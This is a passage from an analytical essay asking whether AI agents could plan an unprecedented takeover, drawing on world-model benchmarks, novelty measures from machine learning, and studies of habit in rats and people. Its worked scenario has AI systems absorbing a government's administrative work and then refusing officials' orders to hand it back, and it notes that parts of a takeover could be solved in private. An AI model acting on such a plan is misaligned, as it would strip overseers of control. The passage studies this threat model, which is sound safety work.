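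*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tested something close to this view. Qwen's developers collected more than ten million records of agents using software, including command lines, web searches, phone apps and desktop programs. They trained models to read the record so far and the agent's next action, then write what the software would return.

The test covered forecasts for 2,170 steps from real agent work, and another model compared each forecast with what happened. The largest specially trained model scored 58.7 out of 100. The general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.3 and 57.8, so they could already predict software about as well as a model built for the purpose. These scores combine accuracy with qualities such as format and completeness, so they don't mean that 58% of the forecasts were right. The best score was 68.5 for software engineering but only 37.8 for web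 search, where the results depend on what people have recently published.

Some of this ability carried over to unfamiliar kinds of forecast. A smaller model trained with reinforcement learning on command-line forecasts alone also scored 5 to 12 points higher on forecasts involving web search, software engineering and calls to outside tools.

The researchers then used a model with 35 billion parameters as an agent, before and after reinforcement learning on forecasts. The training included no multi-step tasks and no use of tools. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks:

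| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

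The training data contained nothing like the last three benchmarks.

In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it tried variations on this until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before looking up the route, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients, which worked. This is counterfactual simulation, since the model predicted that an action would fail and chose another one because of it.

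When the model wrote down a forecast before acting, the forecast was correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. The researchers call this direct evidence that better prediction caused the better scores. That is plausible, but the training may also have taught the model facts about software that would help it without forecasting. A cleaner test would be to stop the model from writing forecasts and measure how much its scores fell.

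A success rate of 78.3% is good enough for an agent that sees the real result after each step and can correct itself, but it is much less useful for planning without that feedback. If the errors were independent, the agent would get five forecasts in a row right about 29% of the time, and ten in a row about 9% of the time. A plan can succeed despite some wrong forecasts, but an agent that had to commit to a long plan in advance would need to be considerably more accurate.

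Language models have also done badly in a game they couldn't have read about. For *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues invented a game, FLUX, and wrote its rules in ordinary language. They also turned the rules into an explicit simulator and trained other agents inside it. Those agents won about 79% of their games, while the language models won 11%. The language models made illegal moves, lost track of the state of the game and planned only a short way ahead.

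This is evidence that current training doesn't guarantee reliable simulation from a written description. But the comparison favours the other agents, because they had practised the game, while the language models had only read the rules and had to keep track of the game in text. An agent that can write programs might build a simulator from the rules, and then its own skill at tracking the game would matter much less.

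Forecasts of the physical world have their own problems. *World Reasoning Arena* (PAN Team, 2026) tested whether models that predict video could show what would follow from different instructions in the same scene. The models had particular trouble when an instruction changed the surroundings rather than the agent's own behaviour, and all of them became less consistent over long sequences. When a language model used their forecasts to plan robot tasks, only some of them improved its planning much, and realistic images weren't enough to ensure an improvement. The paper rated the PAN Team's own model among the most balanced. These results fit LeCun's complaint about physical prediction.

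### Mathematics without precedent

In 2026, AI systems produced several mathematical results that no person had found before:

- In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported.
- By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says, roughly, that certain polynomial maps that can be undone near every point can be undone everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.
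- In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude.

These results weren't in the models' training data, so the models couldn't have copied them. They refute more decisively than the small recombination experiments the claim that models only repeat what they have read. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the last result isn't evidence of what Claude can do alone, but neither of them had an existing proof to imitate.

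These results also show that AI systems can work out consequences that nobody had worked out before. This resembles simulation, but people's reactions don't follow from definitions the way mathematical consequences do.

Mathematical proofs can also be checked unusually well. Alpöge's proof was written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four more checks of all or part of the proof, none of which found an error.

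People could know the proof was right without understanding it. Rubinstein also began writing a human-readable guide, which had reached 265 pages two days after the release. The guide still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Nobody could check a plan involving a government this way.

A checker makes even an unreliable system useful. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. With 5,000 independent attempts and a way to check them all, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof. With a single attempt and no checker, its chance is 0.1%. Mathematical facts also stay the same while someone tries to prove them, whereas people who discover a plan against them usually change their behaviour.

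The case of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that an AI system could foresee how a takeover would unfold, but it is relevant to parts of one. A takeover could include technical problems that a system can solve and check in private, under conditions much like those in mathematics.

### Work that nobody can check exactly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They note that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks. In their first tests, they asked frontier agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

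Results on the Remote Labor Index are more favourable. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how well AI agents do freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

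These findings are compatible because performance on open-ended work can rise quickly while performance on verifiable work rises faster. A freelance project with a clear brief is also less open-ended than a research programme. Still, the index makes it hard to argue that AI systems can succeed only where a computer can check the answer. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so tests of last year's models are weak evidence of what current models can't do.

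Yet even the best agent fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. Freelance work is also more forgiving than a takeover would be. A client who dislikes a design can ask for another version, and has no reason to sabotage the project. An agent could do very well on the index by producing good work from a brief, with little need to predict how anyone would react to it.

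## What counts as unprecedented for a trained model

Each of those freelance projects was new in that no client had asked for exactly that design or report before, but nobody concludes from this that an agent must simulate the future to complete one. So the skeptic must mean something stronger by calling a takeover unprecedented, and needs a measure of how closely a new situation resembles those in training. Researchers have several such measures, and which cases count as new depends on the measure.

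### Inside and outside the hull

Interpolation means estimating what lies between known cases, and extrapolation means estimating what lies beyond them. The usual way to make this exact is the convex hull. If each case has two measurements, we can plot it as a point on paper, stick a pin in every point and stretch a rubber band around the pins. The hull is everything inside the band. Formally, a new case x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the known cases:

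x = Σαᵢxᵢ, where every αᵢ is between 0 and 1 and Σαᵢ = 1

Suppose a program predicts how long a rover's drive will take from its distance and slope, and was trained on three drives: 100 metres at 2°, 100 metres at 10° and 300 metres at 2°. A drive of 150 metres at 4° is inside the convex hull of these drives, because it equals half of the first plus a quarter of each of the others. A drive of 300 metres at 10° is outside, although the training data includes a drive that long and a slope that steep, so a new combination of familiar values can count as extrapolation even with only two measurements.

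With more measurements, there are more ways to be outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points scattered evenly at random through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero if

N < 2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, this threshold is 2⁵⁰ ÷ 100, or roughly 11 trillion samples. It takes far more samples than that before a new point will almost certainly fall inside the hull, although Balestriero and colleagues state that exceeding the threshold is enough. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) proved in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* that the hull fills most of the ball only when N reaches about d^((d+1)/2), which is 10¹⁰¹ for 100 dimensions. If the points follow a bell curve instead, about e^(d/2)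 are enough, or 5 × 10²¹. These formulas describe the limit of very many dimensions, so the figures for 100 are rough. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has far more dimensions than that, at 3,072.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from three standard collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR) and larger ones (ImageNet). They measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. That share dropped exponentially as they used more pixels and was negligible long before they reached the full image. They then repeated the test using the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to represent each image. When they picked 10 of those numbers at random, 90 to 95% of the test images were inside the hull. With 30 numbers, 0 to 14% were, depending on the collection.

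Yet trained networks label most such test images correctly, so learned responses can work outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do on new cases. By this measure a takeover would be unprecedented, but so would a new photograph of a cat and, very probably, a routine email drafted by a language model. Being outside the hull therefore doesn't distinguish takeovers from ordinary tasks. LeCun co-wrote this paper, and his case against language-model agents doesn't depend on the hull.

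### Distance from familiar examples

How far a case lies outside the training data may matter more than whether it lies outside at all. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the convex hull of its training set, but only moderately far. The farthest CIFAR-10 photograph was about a quarter of the hull's diameter away, and random points would have been much farther. Yousefzadeh distinguishes this moderate extrapolation from tasks entirely outside the scope of the training, such as finding tumours in liver scans with a program trained on photographs of shoes.

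Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that Balestriero and colleagues had drawn the hull in the wrong space. A village halfway along a road that curves round a lake is between the towns at either end, but it isn't on the straight line between them. Similarly, a network may arrange images along a curved surface with few dimensions. For small image networks with 128 neurons in the last hidden layer, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress and then reconstruct the values of those neurons. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull.

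With 16 numbers per image, only about half the images fell outside the hull of the training examples, so the two measures could be compared. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network would label an image correctly, and hull membership added little reliable information. The network was likely to correctly label an image close to a training example even if the image was just outside the hull, and was more likely to mislabel one that was far from any example, even inside the hull.

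This is much closer to what the skeptic needs, because we can measure the distance before we know whether the model will succeed. But the evidence comes from small networks that recognise digits and tiny photographs. Nobody has defined a comparable distance for plans and shown that a language model succeeds less often as that distance grows. A model's own representation can also mislead us about what is familiar. Yousefzadeh notes that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat.

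### A direction in which nothing has varied

Suppose the rover's three drives all crossed sand of the same depth. The program could reach the drive of 300 metres at 10° by adding the second and third drives and subtracting the first, but no such sum would give it a drive across deeper sand. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) calls it hyperpolation to generalise in a direction in which the data never varied, such as sand depth here. In his terms, a case outside the convex hull calls for extrapolation if we can reach it with weights that add up to 1, some of them negative, and for hyperpolation if we can't.

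This sounds impossible, since the data contain no direct evidence about the new direction. Ord's main example shows that it sometimes isn't. Imagine scientists who have measured a wavy curve along a single line and worked out its formula:

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 looks arbitrary. But if the line runs through a wider plane at y = −20, then 400 is just y², and the curve is a slice through

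f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²))

This is a circular ripple, like the one a pebble makes in a pond. It is simpler than the slice, and it also lets the scientists predict heights off the line. They have measured a height of about 0.99 at x = 15, y = 20, which is 25 units from the centre of the ripple (15² + 20² = 25²). They can now predict the same height at x = 7, y = 24, which is also 25 units from the centre, although they have only taken measurements at y = 20.

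Infinitely many other surfaces fit the same curve, including one that extends it unchanged in the new direction. The ripple is a good guess only because it is so simple, and Ord suspects that hyperpolation may give a single best answer only where the whole is simpler than the slice.

Hyperpolation captures the skeptic's intuition about takeovers rather well. Humans were in charge of human institutions in all the records of real events that a model has read. If a takeover changes whether humans are in charge, the data contain no variation in that variable, and there is no obvious simple formula to fill the gap. But the variable depends on how we describe the event. If it is whether the group in power stays in power, history has plenty of variation.

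Ord thought in 2024 that AI systems lacked fundamental creativity largely because they were bad at hyperpolation. He found it suggestive that no general-purpose model seemed to have produced a new result in maths or science. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have removed that evidence, but a result can be new without leading in a new direction. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The AI applied algebraic number theory to the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. According to the essay, an expert in that theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one.

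The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, but also mentions mathematicians already discussing what its new ideas might make possible. People will need a long time to digest the proof, so the judgement that it needed no new kind of mathematics could change.

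In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord called the unit distance result impressive but said that AI had not shown it could create a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. He allowed that this might come soon. His claim has therefore narrowed from new results to new theories.

The narrower claim supports the skeptic only if a takeover needs something like a new theory, and people are bad at judging in advance whether a problem needs one. Zador recalls that in October 2026 Terence Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis was out of AI's reach and that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved it five weeks later. Tao misjudged this even though he knows far more about number theory than anyone knows about takeovers.

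Ord also describes an exception, in which AI systems turn a single photograph into a short film. This means extending the photograph into time, a dimension in which it doesn't vary at all. The systems can do this because they were trained on many first frames paired with the films that followed, so extending a picture is routine for them even when the picture is new. A language model has likewise been trained on many accounts of situations and what came of them, including imaginary ones. It may have learned a general habit of extending situations, though the habit isn't guaranteed to be accurate where the accounts were guesses.

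### New parts, new arrangements and new rules

Another test is whether a plan contains unfamiliar parts or only arranges familiar ones in an unfamiliar way. The skeptic's opponents rely on this distinction when they split a task until every step is locally in-distribution. But the answer depends on the size of the parts, because if they are small enough, every plan consists of familiar parts and only their arrangement can be new. Ord remarks that someone could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, and nobody would say that the theory was already in the Bible.

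Whether a situation is unprecedented may also depend on whether the world still works by the same rules as it did in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) distinguishes two changes that can occur between training and use. In covariate shift, the distribution of the model's inputs, P(X), changes, so the model meets different situations, but the same situation still leads to the same result. In concept shift, the distribution of outcomes given those inputs, P(Y|X), changes, so a familiar situation leads to a different result. Intervening in the mechanisms that produce the data can cause either shift.

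The rover faces covariate shift if it has mostly driven on gentle slopes and now has to climb steep ones. It faces concept shift if one of its wheels jams, because the same command on the same slope now turns it to one side. Habits are much less reliable under concept shift, because the rover repeats the response that used to work, and nothing about the slope indicates that it has stopped working.

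No method can prepare a model for arbitrary changes, according to the paper, but training can prepare it for changes it has already met in a milder form. In one experiment, a network learned to classify coloured digits from two sets of training data. Colour predicted the right label better than shape did in both sets, but its advantage was larger in one than in the other. In the test, the link between colour and label was reversed. Ordinary training would have taught the network to rely on colour, so the researchers penalised it for doing better on one set than on the other. It learned to ignore colour and go by shape, which still predicted the label in the test. With this penalty, seeing the link with colour vary was enough to make the network stop relying on colour, without having to forecast the reversal.

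### One plan, several verdicts

Suppose AI systems already handle a government's payroll, permits and purchasing. Over some years they take on more of the work, until officials can no longer do it themselves. The officials then tell the systems to hand the work back, and the systems refuse. The table compares this plan with the ordinary task of running next month's payroll.

| Measure of novelty | Next month's payroll | The takeover plan | Do habits fail on this kind of novelty? |
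|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull of the raw data | New | New | Often not |
| Far from training examples in a learned representation | Familiar | Probably familiar until the refusal | More often as distance grows, in small image networks |
| Unfamiliar parts | Familiar | Mostly familiar | Often |
| Unfamiliar arrangement | Familiar | New | Sometimes, less after practice at combining |
| A direction in which the data never varied | Familiar | New, if human control is the variable | Often, unless training taught the model to extend such cases |
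| Changed causal rules | Familiar | Perhaps new once officials are alarmed | Usually, unless training included similar changes |

My judgements about the plan are open to dispute, but no reasonable set of judgements would make the rows match. So two people can both be right when one calls the plan unprecedented and the other calls it routine.

The skeptic's argument needs a measure of novelty that counts the takeover as new but not the payroll, and habits must fail in the cases it counts as new. Checking whether a case falls outside the convex hull of the training data meets neither requirement. Novelty of arrangement separates the two tasks, but experiments on combining skills show that learned responses often handle new arrangements. Distance in a learned representation could meet both requirements, but it would have to be measured for plans. Hyperpolation comes close, but whether an event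 qualifies depends on how it is described.

A change in the causal rules best supports the skeptic's case, but only if it affects an essential step of the plan and is unlike any change that training covered. The obvious candidate is the refusal, where officials who have always answered the systems' messages with approval may answer the same messages by cutting off the power.

Even this verdict depends on what X includes. If X is only the message, the rules have changed, because the same message now gets a different answer. If X also includes the officials' alarm, the rules may not have changed, since the officials may be behaving much as alarmed officials always have. Human writing describes such behaviour at length, and a system that noticed the alarm could have a learned response to it. So the skeptic has to show that people would react to an AI takeover in ways that their reactions to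 earlier threats don't reveal, or that the system couldn't tell when their attitude had changed. Either may be true, but the fact that no AI takeover has happened isn't enough to show it.

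## How far habits adapt when the world changes

When officials who have always approved a system's requests stop doing so, a familiar action no longer has the same result. Psychologists have studied such changes in experiments for decades, mostly with rats pressing levers. They train an animal or a person to do something, change one fact about the world, and see whether the behaviour changes before the learner has practised under the new conditions. If it does, the behaviour depended on some knowledge of its outcome; if not, it looks like a habit.

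Experimenters can change how much an outcome is worth or which outcome an action leads to. Some learners adapt immediately to a change in an outcome's worth but not to a change in what their actions lead to. If officials stopped approving, the change would be of the second kind.

### Making a reward worthless

Goal-directed control means choosing an action based on its expected outcome and that outcome's current value. Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested for it with a method called outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Then they gave each rat an aversion to one of the two foods. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the lever earned sucrose pellets, and injections of lithium chloride created the aversion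 by making the rats ill.

Some of the rats now disliked the food they had worked for, while a control group disliked the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it brought no food, so they couldn't learn during the test that it led to one they disliked. The rats that disliked the earned food still pressed less than the controls. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked, so the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

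In 1982, Adams published evidence that practice can remove this flexibility. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), moderately trained rats work less for a devalued food, but extensively trained rats keep pressing a lever for it. These rats can still adjust through experience. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their reward pressed as much as other rats while pressing produced no food, but less once it produced food again.

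Even a rat that has had little practice may not adjust every step of a plan. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. They made half of the rats ill right after they drank it. The next day, those rats cut back on the second action but not on the first. In another experiment, rats cut back on the first action if they had tasted the solution again before the test. So an animal may keep taking the early steps of a plan after the goal has lost its value, at least until the animal has experienced the new value itself.

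### Habits are hard to train into people

It would be natural to expect the same of people, and in 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through long training, using four kinds of task:

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
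|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pressing keys to earn coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
| Pressing keys to earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
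| Pressing keys to earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days | The same |

None of the five attempts showed that longer training makes people adapt less well. In the shock experiment, people cut their presses for the disconnected wrist by 74% and for the other wrist by 2%, and long training did not significantly reduce this difference. In New York, the people with three days of training had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for the others, and still adapted about as well. The noise experiment came closest to finding an effect, but the group with the most training did no worse than the group with the least.

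Longer or more natural training may produce habits more reliably. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on people's phones, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. Yet the people who engaged most with the game, and so got the most practice, were more likely to remain goal-directed. The amount of practice alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a person's behaviour has become inflexible, and there is even less reason to rely on it for a neural network.

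### One lever, three learners

A worked example shows why some learners adapt and others don't. Suppose that pressing a lever puts a food pellet into a hopper 90% of the time, and that a full hopper always drops its pellet into a tray. A pellet is worth 1. The agent could instead drink from a spout, which is worth 0.3. Three kinds of learner would all value the lever at 0.9, for different reasons:

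- A stored-value learner keeps only the number 0.9, the average of what its presses have brought.
- A planner keeps each link separately and multiplies them when it has to choose: 0.9 (the press fills the hopper) × 1 (the hopper delivers) × 1 (the pellet's worth).
- A learner with a successor representation keeps a forecast of where each action eventually leads. Here the forecast is 0.9 pellets per press, which it multiplies by what a pellet is worth.

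Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation. It is the intermediate design that did well in the building when the reward moved and badly when a passage closed. In general, it gives a state s the value

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is how much time the agent expects to spend in state s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there.

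Now suppose an experimenter makes pellets worthless by feeding the agent until it wants no more. In a separate test, the experimenter leaves the pellets alone but blocks the hopper, and lets the agent find out, away from the lever, that a full hopper no longer delivers anything. Each learner returns to the lever with these values:

| Learner | At first | Pellet worthless | Hopper blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
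| Stored value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Successor representation | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Planner | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0 × 1 = 0 |

The successor representation adapts when the pellet becomes worthless because it stores rewards separately from its forecast of future states. It fails when the hopper is blocked because that forecast combines the two links leading to the pellet into a single number, so the agent can't update one link without relearning the combined number.

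The learners that fail do eventually catch up. If each press moves the lever's stored value a tenth of the way toward the value of what the press brought, the lever's value falls below the spout's after 11 wasted presses.

The stored-value learner may be the wrong model of habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points to newer accounts in which repeating an action strengthens the habit, whether or not the action is rewarded. The phone game also gave some reason for doubt, because an exploratory analysis linked learning from stored values to goal-directed behaviour rather than to habits.

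### People adapt better to new rewards than to new links

People's behaviour suggests that they sometimes use something like a successor representation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test in which people first learn two three-picture sequences, each leading to a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, where the experimenters have swapped either the rewards or the final pictures. Finally, they say which opening picture they prefer. Either swap should reverse their preference, even though they haven't seen the opening pictures since the swap.

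When 58 people played 20 short games of this kind, they shifted their preferences both after the rewards were swapped and after the links were, so they weren't relying on stored values alone. But they shifted less after a change in the links, and took longer to answer. A model that combined planning with a successor representation fitted their choices better than a model of either alone.

A simpler explanation is that people do plan, but learn about links more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner of this kind. A second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle, counts against this explanation. In one condition, a large new reward appeared in a room, which made a different door the best choice from the middle of the castle. People had to learn only about the reward, but switching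 doors changed where their first move would eventually lead. They adapted about as poorly as they did to changed links.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) looked for signs of planning in every choice, without stopping to devalue a reward. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. The first choice in each pair was between options A and B. A led to a red screen 70% of the time and to a green one 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, which paid money with probabilities that drifted slowly.

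The informative trials are those in which something unusual happens. Suppose someone picks A, lands on green and wins. A learner that simply repeats whatever paid will pick A again. A planner will reason that green now looks better and that B is the likelier way to reach it. If the win raises green's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.6 while red stays at 0.5, then

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

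so the planner switches to B *because* A paid off. People did some of each. In the model that fitted their choices best, stored values had a median weight of 61% and planning 39%.

The 39% does not measure how well people can plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task offered little reward for planning, so people may not have thought it worth the effort. Planning also takes working memory. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), people plan less in this task when they have to keep other things in mind. A successor representation would also produce the same switch to B, because it combines a stored forecast of where A and B lead with up-to-date rewards.

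### Planner-like behaviour from training without a model

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning to reinforcement learn* that a network trained only by rewarding its successful actions need not behave like a learner that repeats whatever was rewarded. They trained a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next, on a long series of related tasks. The network received its last action and reward as input, and a standard model-free method adjusted its connections to make rewarded actions more likely.

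In the researchers' simplest example, a network chose between two slot machines with unknown odds. It trained on 20,000 rounds of 100 plays each, with new odds in every round. The researchers then froze its connections, so that it could no longer learn in the usual way, and gave it 300 new pairs of machines. It still learned which machine paid better. The best versions did better than two standard algorithms designed for such problems, though not as well as the optimal one. When the researchers hid the rewards from the network, it did no better than chance. Training had evidently given the network a way to learn through changes in its activity, without changes to its connections.

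In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that part of the brain works like this. Their model behaved like a planner in the two-step task (*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, 2023), although its training method used no model of the task.

This makes it hard to infer how an agent will act from how it was trained, which further weakens LeCun's argument, since that argument is based on how developers train language-model agents. A language model's log could let it adapt as it works, much as the network's activity let the network adapt.

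Still, planner-like behaviour isn't necessarily planning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* holds that solving the two-step task requires an internal representation of which option leads where. But four memorised rules would produce much the same first choices:

- After a win on the usual screen, repeat the first choice.
- After a win on the unusual screen, switch.
- After a loss on the usual screen, switch.
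- After a loss on the unusual screen, repeat.

Training could reinforce these rules directly. An experimenter could distinguish them from planning by swapping the screens so that A now usually leads to green. An agent that had memorised which screen was usual would get its switches backwards, whereas a planner would change its choices once it had learned about the swap. An agent trained on many such swaps might also cope, because it had learned a habit of noticing them. Wang and colleagues tested their networks on new tasks of the kind used in training, or slight variations of it, so the networks' success is evidence that they can adapt to familiar kinds of change.

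### Testing a language-model agent

An experimenter could run both tests on a language-model agent using two buttons and two lockers. The left button earns a copper token, which opens a locker with a prize worth 10 points. The right button earns a silver token, which opens a locker with a prize worth 2 points. Reinforcement learning teaches the agent to press left. For the devaluation test, the experimenter makes the 10-point prize worthless. For the changed-consequence test, the prizes keep their values, but each token now opens the other locker. The agent learns about the change in a separate phase that begins at the lockers. It then returns to the buttons and gets no feedback.

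The right button is now the better choice in both tests. A stored-value learner would fail both, a learner using a successor representation would pass only the devaluation test, and a planner would pass both.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, have worked out a devaluation test for AI agents in detail but have not run it. They want to use it to study compulsions in people. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, devalue the outcome, and test both without feedback. If the agent kept working for the worthless outcome, there would be two explanations to separate:

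| | Habit too strong | Goal-directed control too weak |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent fails | Only after long training | After brief or long training |
| Does it know which action earns what? | Yes | Poorly |
| If experimenters silence the path from cue to response | It adapts again | It still fails |

They consider the last row the most informative because silencing part of a network changes the agent but not the text it reads. The method works only if experimenters can find separate parts for habits and goals, and a language model may not have separate parts for them.

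The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each cover part of this, but none combined long training, a change the agent learned about separately, and a test without feedback. A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift switched the goals of agents that managed simulated investments, for instance between raising profits and cutting emissions. When switching alone caused an agent's stated goal to drift, the agent almost always described a blend of the old and new goals. Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game resembled a devaluation announced in words, and only one of the twelve small models he tested fully adjusted to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed the layout of grid worlds without making them harder, and searched the agent's internal activity for information about its goal.

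### When the agent can simply read about the change

A rat has to taste the food, but an experimenter can tell a language model what has changed. How much this spoils the test depends on what the model hears:

- "Press the right-hand button from now on." The agent only has to obey.
- "The large prize is now worth nothing." The agent has to connect the left button with that prize.
- "Each token now opens the other locker." The agent has to trace both buttons through the tokens and lockers to the prizes.

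An agent that responds correctly to the last message has worked out the result of an action under conditions it has never acted in. This is a modest form of counterfactual simulation, since every link between the action and its result is either familiar or spelled out. De Wit and colleagues similarly suspected that announcing a stock market crash might prompt people to think about their goals, which would hide any habits they had formed.

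Even if the experimenter doesn't mention the change, an agent whose log still includes the visit to the lockers can read there that its copper token opened the wrong locker, which is nearly as informative as being told. The experimenter therefore has to clear the log and convey the change by further training. The agent then has to combine what its network has learned in two separate periods of training, as the rats combined what they knew about the lever with what they knew about the food.

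Unlike rats, language models have learned from text about habits, so an agent might persist after long training because psychology textbooks describe that behavior. Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose a "told copy", a copy of the model that gets a description of the training in words instead of going through it. Researchers must first check on another task that the copy can use such a description. If the told copy then persists in the same way, the experiment can't distinguish a trained habit from a continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none ran this control.

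A failed test would be hard to interpret even with a comparison copy of the agent that is told about the change. The agent may have lost track of the tokens through lack of ability rather than habit. It may also have got stuck repeating itself. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives such loops as a reason why counting how often a model persists can't separate habitual from deliberate behaviour.

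Passing the devaluation test would show that the agent's choice depends on what the outcome is worth, which rules out a pure habit of pressing left. It wouldn't show that the agent can handle changed consequences, because an agent that uses a successor representation can pass without that ability. Passing the changed-consequence test without being told would be stronger evidence of planning, especially if the agent had never trained on swaps. It would also be relevant to whether an agent uses the knowledge its choices reveal, which the world-model theorems don't settle. But the agent would have seen every link before choosing, including the swapped ones, whereas nobody would have seen how officials react to a first takeover.

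An agent that adapts only when it reads about a change might still respond sensibly to alarmed messages from officials. But it would learn of the alarm only after its own actions had caused it, and by then the officials might have cut off its access.

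## How people have handled situations without precedent

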